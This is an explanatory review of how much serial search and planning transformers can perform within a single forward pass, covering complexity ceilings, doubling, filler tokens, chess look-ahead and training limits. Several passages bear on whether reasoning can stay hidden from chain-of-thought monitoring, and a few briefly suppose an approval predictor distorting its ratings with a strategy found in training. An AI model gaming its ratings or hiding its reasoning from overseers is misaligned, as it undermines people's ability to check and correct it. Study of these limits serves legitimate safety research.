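The results so far concern the worst case, where one wrong answer counts as failure. He et al. instead study the share of inputs a single pass can get right. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can reach on inputs from a given distribution. A task is average-case serial if its ceiling stays below 100% by some fixed amount as inputs get longer. It is maximally serial if the ceiling is no better than guessing.

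A shallow circuit's maximum accuracy can be high even when some inputs are hard. Suppose nearly all lists of shuffles contain at most three that move any cups. A shallow circuit can pick out those few by counting and then multiply them. It fails on the rare lists where many shuffles move cups, but its accuracy is close to 100%.

With random lists from S5, a circuit can count the odd permutations to find whether the product is odd or even. This rules out half of the 120 possible answers, so a guess among the rest is right one time in 60. Random lists from A5 offer no such shortcut. If NC1 is larger than TC0 in a slightly stronger sense, one that covers every sufficiently long input length, the highest possible accuracy for A5 is 1/60, the same as guessing.

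He and colleagues prove this by disguising a hard list as a random one. Take any list g₁, g₂, …, gₙ and choose random elements h₀, h₁, …, hₙ. Replace each gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹·gᵢ·hᵢ. In the product of the new list, each hᵢ from h₁ to hₙ₋₁ meets its inverse and cancels, leaving

h₀⁻¹·(g₁g₂…gₙ)·hₙ

The new list is completely random, but anyone who has h₀ and hₙ can recover the original product from the new one. If a shallow circuit did slightly better than guessing on random lists, we could run it on many disguised copies of one hard list in parallel and work out the correct product from the pattern of its answers. That would give a constant-depth circuit for every list, contradicting the assumption.

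Three theorems connect the ceiling to chains of thought. The first covers the case where an experimenter replaces the model's chain with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler tokens or a copy of the question. The model then answers in one pass over text that a shallow circuit could have prepared, so its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling.

The second theorem limits how well a shallow circuit can imitate the model's chains. Let η be the total variation distance between the circuit's chains and the model's, which is 0 if both write each chain with the same probability and 1 if they never write the same chain. The model's accuracy is at most the ceiling plus η, so if a model always multiplies long A5 lists correctly, any shallow imitation of its chains has η of at least about 59/60. By the third theorem, some shallow circuit can get the answer from the question and the finished chain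 at least as accurately as the model does, because the model itself gets the answer from them in one pass.

He and colleagues prove these theorems for every transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision, regardless of how it was trained. Only the value of the ceiling for A5 depends on the conjecture.

### Small transformers without a chain

The small networks from He and colleagues had two, four or eight layers, and their accuracy collapsed once the lists got too long. The researchers measured how many elements of a list from A5 each network could track in one pass. A network counted as tracking the list up to a given position if it got the running product right at least 90% of the time at that position and every earlier one. The two-layer networks tracked about 8 elements, the four-layer networks about 30 and the eight-layer networks about 110.

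A network that did one multiplication per layer would have tracked only two, four or eight elements. The trained networks tracked many more, and doubling the number of layers nearly quadrupled the number they could track. So a plan with more steps than the network has layers may still fit in one pass.

These lengths also depend on what the networks learned. During training, He and colleagues gave them the correct running product at every position. Networks trained on only the final answer did no better than guessing, even when they just had to add eight numbers modulo 60. For the solvable group A4 × Z5, a shallow circuit can find the whole product, but the networks stalled at 25% accuracy on lists of 128 elements. They had learned the part that depends on counts and guessed among the four remaining answers. The lengths for A5 are therefore better evidence of what a shallow network can do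 than of its limits.

### Erasing a finished chain

Other small networks learned to write out each running product before answering, and multiplied lists of up to 128 A5 elements with 100% accuracy. When He and colleagues replaced the finished chains of products with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). Networks trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers still needed their chains. On lists of 32 elements, they got 71% to 80% right with the chains and at most 1.9% without them.

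This fits the first theorem, but the theorem doesn't explain the whole drop. Accuracy also fell to chance on the clock problem, which a shallow circuit can solve completely, and on A5 lists of only eight elements, which a four-layer network can learn to multiply in one pass. In those cases the networks could have learned to answer without a chain but hadn't. Training also seems to explain why four-layer networks failed even when their chains skipped only every second product, since networks of the same depth can track about 30 elements in one pass.

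He and colleagues then tested open-weight Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They described the A5 problem as rotations of an object with 60 named orientations and included the effect of each rotation in the prompt. With its full chain of thought, the largest model got 62% right with four rotations, 29% with eight and 4% with sixteen. With filler instead, no model got more than 3% right at any length.

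Four rotations are well within what a shallow network can do, since two-layer networks tracked eight elements. The result therefore shows that these models haven't learned to solve this task in one pass, not that their depth prevents it. Accuracy fell just as far on the solvable groups, where He and colleagues had expected filler to do little harm, which supports the same conclusion.

They also replaced chains with filler on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. On MATH-500, this lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points. It lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 82 points on the 2024 AIME and 69 points on the 2025 AIME. These losses measure how much the models depended on their chains. They don't prove that every single-pass network must fail, because nobody knows the best accuracy a single pass can reach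 on these problems.

In their final step, the models seem mostly to find an answer that the chain already contains. When He and colleagues kept only the first half of Qwen3-32B's chains on the 2024 AIME, the model got 33% of the problems right, and the correct answer already appeared in 38% of the shortened chains. With three quarters of the chain, the figures were 60% and 68%. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points.

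Shuffling the tokens in the chain hurt performance as much as removing the chain, even though the correct answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains. He et al. attribute this to the serial work of putting the tokens back in order, but their theory doesn't require that explanation. They construct two networks that write identical chains but respond to shuffling in opposite ways, so a drop in performance can reflect how a network reads its chain.

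Without a chain of thought, the four models still solved 13% to 33% of the MATH-500 problems, and the largest model solved the most. The share of problems that depended on the chain of thought was about the same across model sizes.

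## What search fits into a shallow pass

Although nobody knows a constant-depth method for tracking cups or searching mazes, methods whose depth grows slowly can fit into one pass.

### Doubling

In the building with eight rooms, each round doubles the number of doors ahead that the notices on the walls cover. After two rounds, the notice in each room shows which room you reach by going through four doors in a row.

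| Starting room | After 1 door | After 2 doors | After 4 doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 7 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 7 | 6 |

Using each column twice gives the next, and another four rounds extend the table to 64 doors. Other distances take few extra rounds. For example, a walk of 100 doors combines jumps of 4, 32 and 64. The walker can take each jump as soon as its column is ready, so the walk takes seven rounds.

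One layer of attention can do a round. Suppose each position stores a room and the room its notice points to. The position uses the second room as its query, finds the position that stores that room as its first, and copies the notice from that position.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, study a version of the walk that goes backward through a text. One hop means finding the last earlier occurrence of the current letter and moving to the letter after it. In "baebcabebdea", the last letter is a. The previous a comes just before a b, so the first hop lands on that b. The b before that one comes just before c, so the second hop lands on c. Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer can make k hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Eight layers are therefore enough for 64 hops. The network needs only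 one attention head per layer, and its vectors don't have to get longer as k grows.

Doubling works here because every position can compute its own next hop regardless of where the search began, and transformers can learn this method. Sanford and colleagues trained small transformers on texts of 100 letters. Four-layer networks learned to make up to 4 hops, five-layer networks up to 8, and six-layer networks up to 16. Their attention patterns closely matched the intermediate jumps that doubling uses.

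Some kinds of attention that use less compute lose this advantage. If most positions can attend only to a window of nearby text, a network needs at least k layers to follow k hops through a long text, unless its window, its vectors or the set of positions that every position can attend to is very large.

Tracking cups is harder than walking through rooms because each shuffle can be different, but doubling still works. The network merges shuffles 1 and 2 into one shuffle, 3 and 4 into another, and so on, then keeps merging the results in pairs. Six rounds reduce 64 shuffles to one. Liu, Ash and colleagues prove in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) that this works for every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time. To summarize a stretch of symbols, the network only has to record which final state each starting state leads to,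 and this record stays the same size however long the stretch is. The depth needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of symbols.

Some automata need even less depth. One example is a walker that follows a list of left and right moves along a row of cells with a wall at each end. Two layers are enough to find the walker's position, however long the row and the list are. Once we know when the walker last touched a wall, its position depends only on the numbers of left and right moves since then, and attention can count those in parallel.

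### What a few more layers buy

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculate how many layers doubling takes for automata and mazes. Their maze method records whether a short route connects each pair of points. In each round, it checks every possible halfway point k and records a route from i to j if it has already recorded routes from i to k and from k to j. Each round takes two layers and doubles the length of the routes covered. In the table, ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

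| Task | Layers needed | Reach of 32 layers | Reach of 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making k hops back through a text | ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 | About 2 billion hops | More hops than any prompt has room for |
| Following an automaton over n tokens | 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 | 64 tokens | 262,144 tokens |
| Finding out whether a route connects two points in a maze of n points | 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 | 128 points | 2.1 billion points |

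With ten more layers, a network can search a maze 32 times as large, but for a maze of n points the method also needs n³ extra positions, one for each combination of start, halfway point and end. That is about 2 million positions for 128 points and about 10^28 for 2.1 billion, so an 80-layer network would run out of positions long before it used all its layers. A million extra positions are enough for 100 points, which takes only 32 layers.

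Sanford and colleagues describe a network that needs much less width when the maze has few corridors. It reads a list of the corridors, and its depth grows with the logarithm of the greatest distance between two points. They also show that no transformer with vectors of moderate length can do much better, if a standard conjecture about parallel computers holds. The conjecture is that many computers with small memories need about log N rounds of messages to tell one ring of N points from two rings of N/2.

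These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers to multiply lists of permutations from A5. The longest list a network could handle doubled with about every 4.8 extra layers, reaching about 300 permutations at 24 layers. Longer vectors helped far less, with each doubling of their length adding only about seven permutations in six-layer networks. If that trend continued, a six-layer network would need vectors with hundreds of trillions of numbers to match the 24-layer one, although the trend comes from only four vector lengths.

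The number of elements a network can handle depends on its training. An eight-layer network would handle about 31 elements according to Merrill and Sabharwal's trend, but the eight-layer networks that He and colleagues trained on the same group handled about 110.

Doubling also becomes impractical when a situation has many possible states, because the method prepares an answer for each one. A building with eight rooms needs eight notices, but a panel with 20 on-off switches has about a million states, and one with 100 switches has about 10^30. A plan that changes many things in the world can likewise involve a huge number of states, unless the network finds a simple description that leaves out most of the details. Theorists expect no such shortcut exists for evaluating circuits and other P-complete problems.

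### Trying every plan at once

If there are too many states for doubling, a network can compare whole plans. With ten options at each step, there are 1,000 three-step plans. The network can follow them all in parallel, using a separate group of neurons for each, and pick the one with the best result. This requires three steps of depth plus the depth needed to compare the results, while trying the plans in turn would take 3,000 steps.

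With ten options at each step, there are a trillion twelve-step plans. Kimi K2, a large open-weight model, uses about 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token, according to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026). At one multiplication per weight, a 1,000-token prompt takes about 32 trillion multiplications. Even if the model used all of them to compare twelve-step plans, there would be only 32 per plan. If judging a plan took a million multiplications, the model could compare 32 million plans, enough to cover every seven-step plan but not every eight-step plan.

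If each step has ten options, a network that tries every plan in parallel needs ten times the width to look one step further. The network's size stays polynomial in the prompt's length only if the number of steps is fixed. If plans get longer as the prompt does, the number of plans grows exponentially.

Memorizing the effects of whole sequences of moves has a similar drawback. Suppose a network has to follow a given list of 64 moves, each chosen from ten possibilities. Eight layers could handle eight moves each, but by Liu and colleagues' estimate, each layer would have to be wide enough to distinguish all 100 million possible eight-move sequences.

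Many plans lead to the same situation, though, and a network can treat those plans as one. In a maze of 128 points with ten corridors leaving each, a trillion routes of twelve corridors start from any point, but they end at no more than 128 points. The maze method tracks the points instead of the routes, so it needs about 2 million extra positions rather than a trillion. Merging doesn't help when every plan leads somewhere different.

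### Pruning with learned judgments

Training can teach a network which options to ignore. If the network keeps only the best two of ten options at each step, it has 4,096 twelve-step plans to search instead of a trillion. With room for about a million plans, it could search 20 steps ahead instead of six, if it has enough layers for that many steps.

Pruning doesn't have to add depth. The network can rate all the options in parallel, so rating a thousand takes no more layers than rating ten. Training can also shape the weights so that poor options never come up, which takes no layers. Depth becomes a problem again if the right judgment at each step depends on the exact result of the previous step, because the network must work out the new situation before it can prune.

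A learned judgment can also replace the last part of a search. A chess player who recognizes a winning position doesn't need to play out the rest of the game to know it is good. Similarly, a network might look ahead only three moves and rate the positions it reaches. Researchers have found that some trained networks look a few moves ahead within one pass.

Narrowing the search this way works only if the network keeps the right options. If it keeps the right option 95% of the time at each step, and its mistakes are independent, it keeps the best twelve-step plan only 54% of the time. What it learned in training about which options to keep may also fail in unfamiliar situations. Similarly, the shortcuts that Liu and colleagues' networks learned worked poorly on sequence lengths not seen in training.

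Training is a long serial process, because each update to the weights builds on the previous ones. An approval predictor could therefore distort its ratings using a strategy that takes a long search to find, if training had already found it. But to invent a new strategy for an unfamiliar situation, it would have to search within a single forward pass.

### Filler tokens as added width

A filler token is an extra token whose content is fixed in advance, such as a dot, usually placed between a question and its answer. Like any longer prompt, filler adds width but almost no depth. Its text carries no intermediate results, so the network can process all the filler tokens in parallel.

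Theorists call this padding. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, show that transformers with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in the strict, DLOGTIME-uniform version of TC0. Earlier work had shown that padding couldn't take a transformer beyond TC0, but not that it was enough to solve every problem in it.

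The proof uses filler tokens to check every candidate at once. Suppose we ask whether any two rooms have doors that lead to each other. Eight rooms make 64 ordered pairs, so 64 filler tokens can each check one. Each token stores 1 if its pair fits and 0 if it doesn't, and an attention layer averages these values. If the average is above zero, such a pair exists. In this building, all 64 tokens store 0. The average also shows whether every pair fits or whether most do. A question about k rooms at once needs n^k tokens in a building of n rooms.

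Harder questions nest several conditions of this kind, and the network works through them one layer at a time, starting with the innermost. The number of layers depends on the question but not on the length of the prompt. A 1990 theorem shows that the questions people can write by nesting conditions, using "most pairs" as well as "some" and "every", are exactly the problems in TC0.

Filler tokens also help compensate for attention's inability to look forward, because they come after the question and can read all of it. Merrill and Sabharwal show that n filler tokens per layer, with no extra layers, are enough to imitate a network in which every position reads the entire prompt.

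Their proof assumes an idealized attention that puts all its weight on the best matches. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that with a polynomial amount of padding, what a transformer can compute depends on its precision and depth. The choice of attention makes no difference, and neither does the length of the vectors, as long as each position has enough bits to identify itself. With a fixed number of layers, a network reaches TC0 if its precision grows at least logarithmically with the length of the prompt, and AC0 if its precision is fixed. These results use a looser kind of uniformity, in which the network may change with the length of the prompt as long as a program with very little memory can construct it.

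Without padding, transformers of similar size probably can't solve every problem in these classes. An attention layer compares about n² pairs of positions, and it is unclear how a network could use those comparisons to do n³ or n⁴ pieces of work. Svete and colleagues conjecture that it can't, but haven't proved it.

### Filler tokens in trained models

Early language models didn't benefit from this extra width. Brauer and colleagues recount that Lanham and colleagues replaced chains of thought with rows of periods in 2023 and found no gain. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) then showed that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only if their training included worked examples whose steps could run in parallel. Training on a mixture of filler and chains that adapted to each problem didn't teach models to use filler. On problems of lengths 12 and 14, accuracy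 with filler stayed at the baseline. One network got more than 95% right at length 10, but it still got 93% with a tenth of the filler, so it was hardly using the filler.

Newer models benefit from filler without any special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer 907 fairly easy competition mathematics problems immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right, and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed each problem in the prompt. Rows of dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well as the numbers. Claude Opus 3, from 2024, was the earliest model with a measurable gain, so models had this ability well before anyone noticed it.

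Repeating the problem five times also raised Opus 4.5 to 51%, and for weaker models repetition usually worked better than filler. One likely reason is that even the opening words of the second copy can draw on the whole problem, because the first copy comes before them.

The gains from filler level off quickly. On arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, counting to 100 as filler raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 47% to 59%, but counting to 1,000 raised it only to 56%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 53% to 32% with filler, but rose to 68% when the problem was repeated. Greenblatt also estimated how long a good student would take to solve each competition problem. By that measure, repetition increased the length of problem a model solved half the time by a factor of about 1.3, and the best models gained about as much from filler.

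GPT-6 Astra gains more. It solves 77% of a set of competition mathematics problems without filler. Ten filler numbers add about 2 percentage points, 100 add about 10, and 500 add about 12, while 1,000 add no more than 500 do. But on one test of strategic reasoning with numerical answers, ten filler numbers lowered its score by 14 points.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) compared 13 models with and without counting to 100. With counting, Opus 4.5's accuracy on four-digit multiplication rose from 72% to 82%. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7 points on multiplication but nothing on arithmetic, and GLM-5 showed no clear gain on either. Opus 4.6 rose from 62% to 92% on arithmetic, but its interface didn't let the researchers write the start of its answers, which may have affected which answers they could include.

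The choice of filler also matters for some models. Counting didn't help Qwen3-235B with multiplication, but other sequences did. Those that hurt most with no worked examples in the prompt tended to help most with ten.

Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from reading anything earlier in the prompt. Qwen3-235B still benefited from the filler on multiplication without worked examples, even though those positions could not have been used to work on the question. The filler may instead have changed how the model distributed its attention, which makes it hard to attribute every gain to extra workspace.

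In other cases there is direct evidence that models compute in the filler. Brauer and colleagues studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on tasks such as adding the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. They converted the vectors at the filler positions into token predictions, using the step the network normally applies after its last layer. The first atomic number appeared at early filler positions and the second at later ones. Their sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both atomic numbers were usually present but the sum was missing. In those cases the model had found the two facts, which it can do in parallel, but failed at the step that depends on both.

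Copying the stored filler data from one problem into another changed the answers. Brauer and colleagues used pairs of problems that differed in one of the two numbers, and ranked every possible token by how likely the model was to output it. Copying the data at all the filler positions moved the answer to the problem the data came from up by about 70 places. The 12 positions where they could most often read the first number produced 93% of this effect, and the other 41 had little effect.

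Filler can also help with problems that look serial, such as a chain of equations in which each value depends on the one before. On this task, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. These gains don't show that filler added depth. In DeepSeek V3, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as they did without filler, but across more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the filler computation looks more like an ordinary single pass, although they base this on a visual comparison of one task. The chain was already short enough to fit into the layers, so the extra width could have made the calculation more reliable without making room for a longer chain.

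Models can add this width themselves by writing filler. When Kimi K2.5 was told to write filler and not to reason in words, it complied in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 46% when it counted to 25 before answering.

All these gains are small compared with those from written reasoning. On Greenblatt's competition problems, Opus 4.5 got at most about 52% right with filler, even when the filler was a count to 3,000. With up to 12,000 tokens of its own reasoning, it got 91%.

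## Look-ahead found inside trained networks

An 80-layer network has enough layers for many rounds of doubling, but training won't necessarily teach it to use them for search. Researchers have to look inside a trained network to find out what it does in one pass. They have learned the most from chess, where good play requires thinking ahead and a conventional chess program can check every answer.

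### A chess network that looks ahead

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program in which a neural network suggests promising moves and a search program tries them out, running the network again on each position it reaches. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network is a transformer with 15 layers that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and a single forward pass gives a probability for every legal move. Even without search, it has a rating above 2,600 on the chess website Lichess, which few people reach.

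Jenner and colleagues chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker version doesn't, because simple rules of thumb probably aren't enough to solve them. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The knight move is only good because of the rook move. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook move during the forward pass, and its choice of the knight move should depend on that representation.

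To test this, they changed one detail of the board that affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They ran Leela on both boards and copied the vector for a single square from one pass into the other, a technique called activation patching. At layer 10, copying the vector for the square where the player's second move would land (h4 in the example) was enough, on average, to lower the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. Copying the vector for the most influential of the squares not directly involved was enough to lower it only to 37%.

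One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from that square back to the square where the first move lands. The weight connecting these two squares is one of about 1.5 million attention weights the network computes in a pass. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

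Other heads each follow the way one kind of piece moves. Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from reading the square where that piece would land, so the network couldn't use them to work out what it would do from there. In 60% of the longer puzzles, this also lowered the right move's chances by at least that much. The network probably uses the same heads for pieces already on the board, which suggests that it applies general rules of movement to future positions and doesn't just recognize memorized patterns.

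They also trained a small classifier, called a probe, to read the player's second move from the network's vectors. It found the right landing square in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

These experiments followed one line of play at a time, so they didn't show whether the network compares lines, as a search would. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used puzzles with two good first moves, each of which the network chose about half the time. Disrupting its information about the second move in one line often made it more likely to choose the other line. Cruz also found traces of the player's third and fourth moves in the network, though the trace of the fourth was faint, and four moves seems to be close to the network's limit.

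*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) splits a newer Leela network's computation into thousands of simpler features. For each of the network's top two moves, the researchers listed the 100 features that influenced it most. Only about 7% of all the features listed were on both lists. The paper concludes that the network evaluates candidate moves in parallel. However, the design of the output encourages the network to use separate features for each move, because it calculates a move's score only from its start and end squares.

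*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examines Maia, an eight-layer network whose level of play can be set without changing its weights. At higher settings, the attention heads that matter for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once, are in later layers.

### Planning done in advance

A network can also play well by learning the results of searches that another program has already done. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024) had Stockfish, the strongest chess program at the time, evaluate every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would take one copy of Stockfish about 24 years to produce.

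Ruoss and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer to predict, in a single pass, the chance of winning that the chess engine Stockfish estimates for a given move after searching. The transformer plays the move with the highest prediction. A typical position has about 30 legal moves and so needs about 30 passes, but these can run in parallel, so choosing a move takes hardly more serial depth than one pass.

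This is called amortized planning, because the searches are run once, during training, and every later use of the network draws on their results. Nearly every game soon reaches a position that nobody has seen before, so the network can't simply recall the answers. The largest network solved 95.4% of the test puzzles, though only 1.33% of them started from a position in the training data. AlphaZero, an earlier program that does search, solved 95.6%.

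On Lichess, the network had a rating of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level, and 2,299 against other programs. It had a little help from Stockfish, which chose among the network's top five moves when all five looked almost certain to win. Without this help, the network might keep switching between winning plans without finishing the game, because it can't tell a win in three moves from a win in five.

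Searching during the game still helps a great deal. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, a Leela network that picked moves without search scored a rating of 2,292, while the full program, with 400 steps of search per move, reached 2,858. They also trained smaller networks with the same number of weights but different numbers of layers. The 2-layer network solved 55% of the puzzles, the 4-layer network solved 41%, and the networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers each solved about 80%. Depth beyond eight layers added little, although the deeper networks also had to be narrower.

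A network trained for amortized planning can still search within a pass. The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied also learned from the recorded searches of an earlier version, and it looks ahead. Doing part of a search may be the most efficient way to predict its result, so knowing how a network was trained isn't enough to tell how it finds its answers.

### Telling search from stored judgment

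Unfamiliar positions are a useful test for search, because a program that searches using the rules can cope with boards unlike any it has seen. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network much like Ruoss and colleagues' to predict Stockfish's best move. They excluded certain kinds of positions from the training data, such as those with three white queens, and then tested the network on unfamiliar boards.

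| Boards | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56% | 94% |
| Starting positions with the back-row pieces shuffled | 96% | 23% | 89% |
| More pieces of one kind than a game starts with | 97% | 30% | 43% |
| A lone king against 2–4 rooks and 3–15 knights, with the other king | 90% | 2% | 14% |

The network nearly always made legal moves, but on the strangest boards it chose poor ones. In the shuffled starting positions many moves are about equally good, so the low match with Stockfish's first choice is weak evidence of poor play. The results on the other strange boards suggest that much of the network's skill is stored judgment about familiar kinds of position. They don't rule out look-ahead, which also fails if the network misjudges the positions it leads to.

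Stored judgment can also override look-ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues and converted the vectors after each layer into move probabilities. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move ranked first at some layer but not in the final output. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. For example, the player's second move was present in the vectors, and cutting the same attention weight in layer 12 made the right first move less likely.

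Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers had learned to favor safe moves. When they adjusted the vectors so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. They also ran the search that produces Leela's training data, and in these positions it put 93% of its weight on the right move on average, so training wasn't pushing the network toward the wrong moves. The network had probably learned a habit that works in most games and applied it where it doesn't. Someone who saw only the move it played would wrongly conclude that it hadn't found the winning one.

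To show that a network searches, an experiment needs a task that the network can't solve by recalling an answer, and it must show that changing an intermediate result changes the output as it would in a search. Good play isn't enough evidence, and neither is a probe that can read a future move from the network's vectors. If the network is searching over several options, making one look worse should shift its choice to another. Cruz's puzzles with two good moves come closest to testing this, but Cruz says they can't show whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

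A complete description of Leela's algorithm would settle the question, but nobody has one. Researchers have described more of the algorithm in a recurrent network (one that runs the same layers repeatedly) that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how that network builds its plans, but can't explain when it switches from one box to another. The paper also notes that a transformer may learn a different method.

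### Rhymes and two-step facts

Language models also choose some words well before writing them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, writes rhyming couplets. One couplet's first line ended with "grab it". At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and the model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted a feature for "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green".

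This is planning, because the model picks a goal and then chooses words that lead to it, but the planning needs little serial search in any one pass. The model can consider several rhymes in parallel, and it writes the line over many passes, each of which can read the plan stored at the line break.

Questions that combine two facts need at least two dependent steps, or hops. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to find Texas before Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas active partway through the pass. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate answer and hadn't just memorized that Dallas goes with Austin.

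A pass can fail at such a question even with plenty of layers, because a network stores its facts in particular layers. Suppose a model finds the state at layer 30 but keeps most of what it knows about capitals in layers 15 to 25. The model then identifies Texas too late to look up its capital. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues found evidence of this problem in *Hopping Too Late* (2024). They copied vectors from later layers into earlier ones and let the pass continue from there. For many questions that a model had got wrong, at least one such copy led it to the right answer. Writing "Texas" before answering has a similar effect, since the word enters the next pass at the first layer.

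Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from studying two-hop latent reasoning*, trained models on invented facts to rule out memorized answers. When the two facts needed for an answer came from separate documents, the models could combine them by writing out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. They succeeded without written reasoning when both facts appeared in the same document or in the prompt, or when one was a real fact from their original training. So these models could combine two facts in one forward pass, but not every pair they had learned. Newer models answer many more questions of this kind without writing anything first.

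### What training finds

Training has to find weights through many small changes, each of which should slightly improve the predictions. If a method doesn't help until every step works, training may have no gradual improvement to follow.

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a task in which a network sees a list of corridors that form either one ring of 2n rooms or two separate rings of n rooms, and has to say whether two marked rooms are connected. Any n − 1 corridors look the same in both cases, so a network that combines fewer than n of them can only guess. With n = 7, three rounds of doubling would cover the distance between the rooms, but a transformer with 10 million weights failed to learn the task for n = 7 or more, even after 100,000 training steps. The amount of training that networks needed rose steeply with n. For a version with three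 rings, the paper proves that, under certain idealized assumptions, no realistic amount of training can make a transformer that starts from random weights do meaningfully better than guessing.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2025) found that small transformers could learn to find paths through networks of points when their training problems included the right mixture of easier and harder examples. For each point, the transformers computed a set of other points reachable from it, and each layer merged these sets to reach further. This resembles the doubling method. But larger networks of points were harder to learn, and giving the transformers more weights didn't solve the problem.

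*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested what models can discover without easier examples. The puzzle is a star with several branches of equal length. Given the point at the end of one branch, a model has to name the first point on that branch, next to the center. Nothing near the center shows which branch is right, so the model has to trace the path between the two points. Xu and colleagues trained each model on branches of a single length and gave it only the correct final answer. They counted a length as solved if the model did detectably better than guessing, so the figures below don't mean it was reliable.

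| Model | Longest branch solved |
|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer with 1.6 million weights, trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, given further training on the puzzle | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt and no further training | 7 steps |

Going from the tiny transformer to GPT-4o added only two steps of look-ahead, although the larger models could handle many more branches. Making the small transformer deeper didn't help, so its limit came from training rather than its number of layers. Models trained on branches of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. But some models trained on shorter branches could then solve branches of up to eight steps, so they had enough layers for a search that models didn't learn when trained directly on the longer branches.

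When a branch was too long, the models often named a later point on the right branch instead of the first one. These mistakes made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors, and they suggest that the models traced the branch backward from its end and stopped too early. When Xu and colleagues taught models to write out the backward steps, the models learned to solve 20-step branches in 20 training updates.

This result seems to differ from Saparov and colleagues' mainly because the training problems were different. According to Xu and colleagues, the small transformers in that earlier work learned to plan at least 15 steps in one pass because their training included short problems as well as long ones. A network that has learned to take two steps can learn a third by repeating what it already does. The running products that the small A5 networks needed during training provided similar guidance.

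Xu and colleagues argue that if the same limit applies to other kinds of reasoning, models will have to write out their complex plans, where people can read them. But their puzzle may make planning strategies unusually hard to discover, whereas ordinary training data contains problems of many lengths. They also couldn't train GPT-5.4 further and didn't test any newer model. An approval predictor that learns only from final ratings would have little guidance toward a long plan that helps only once it is complete. But if it starts as a language model, earlier training may already have taught it the shorter steps.

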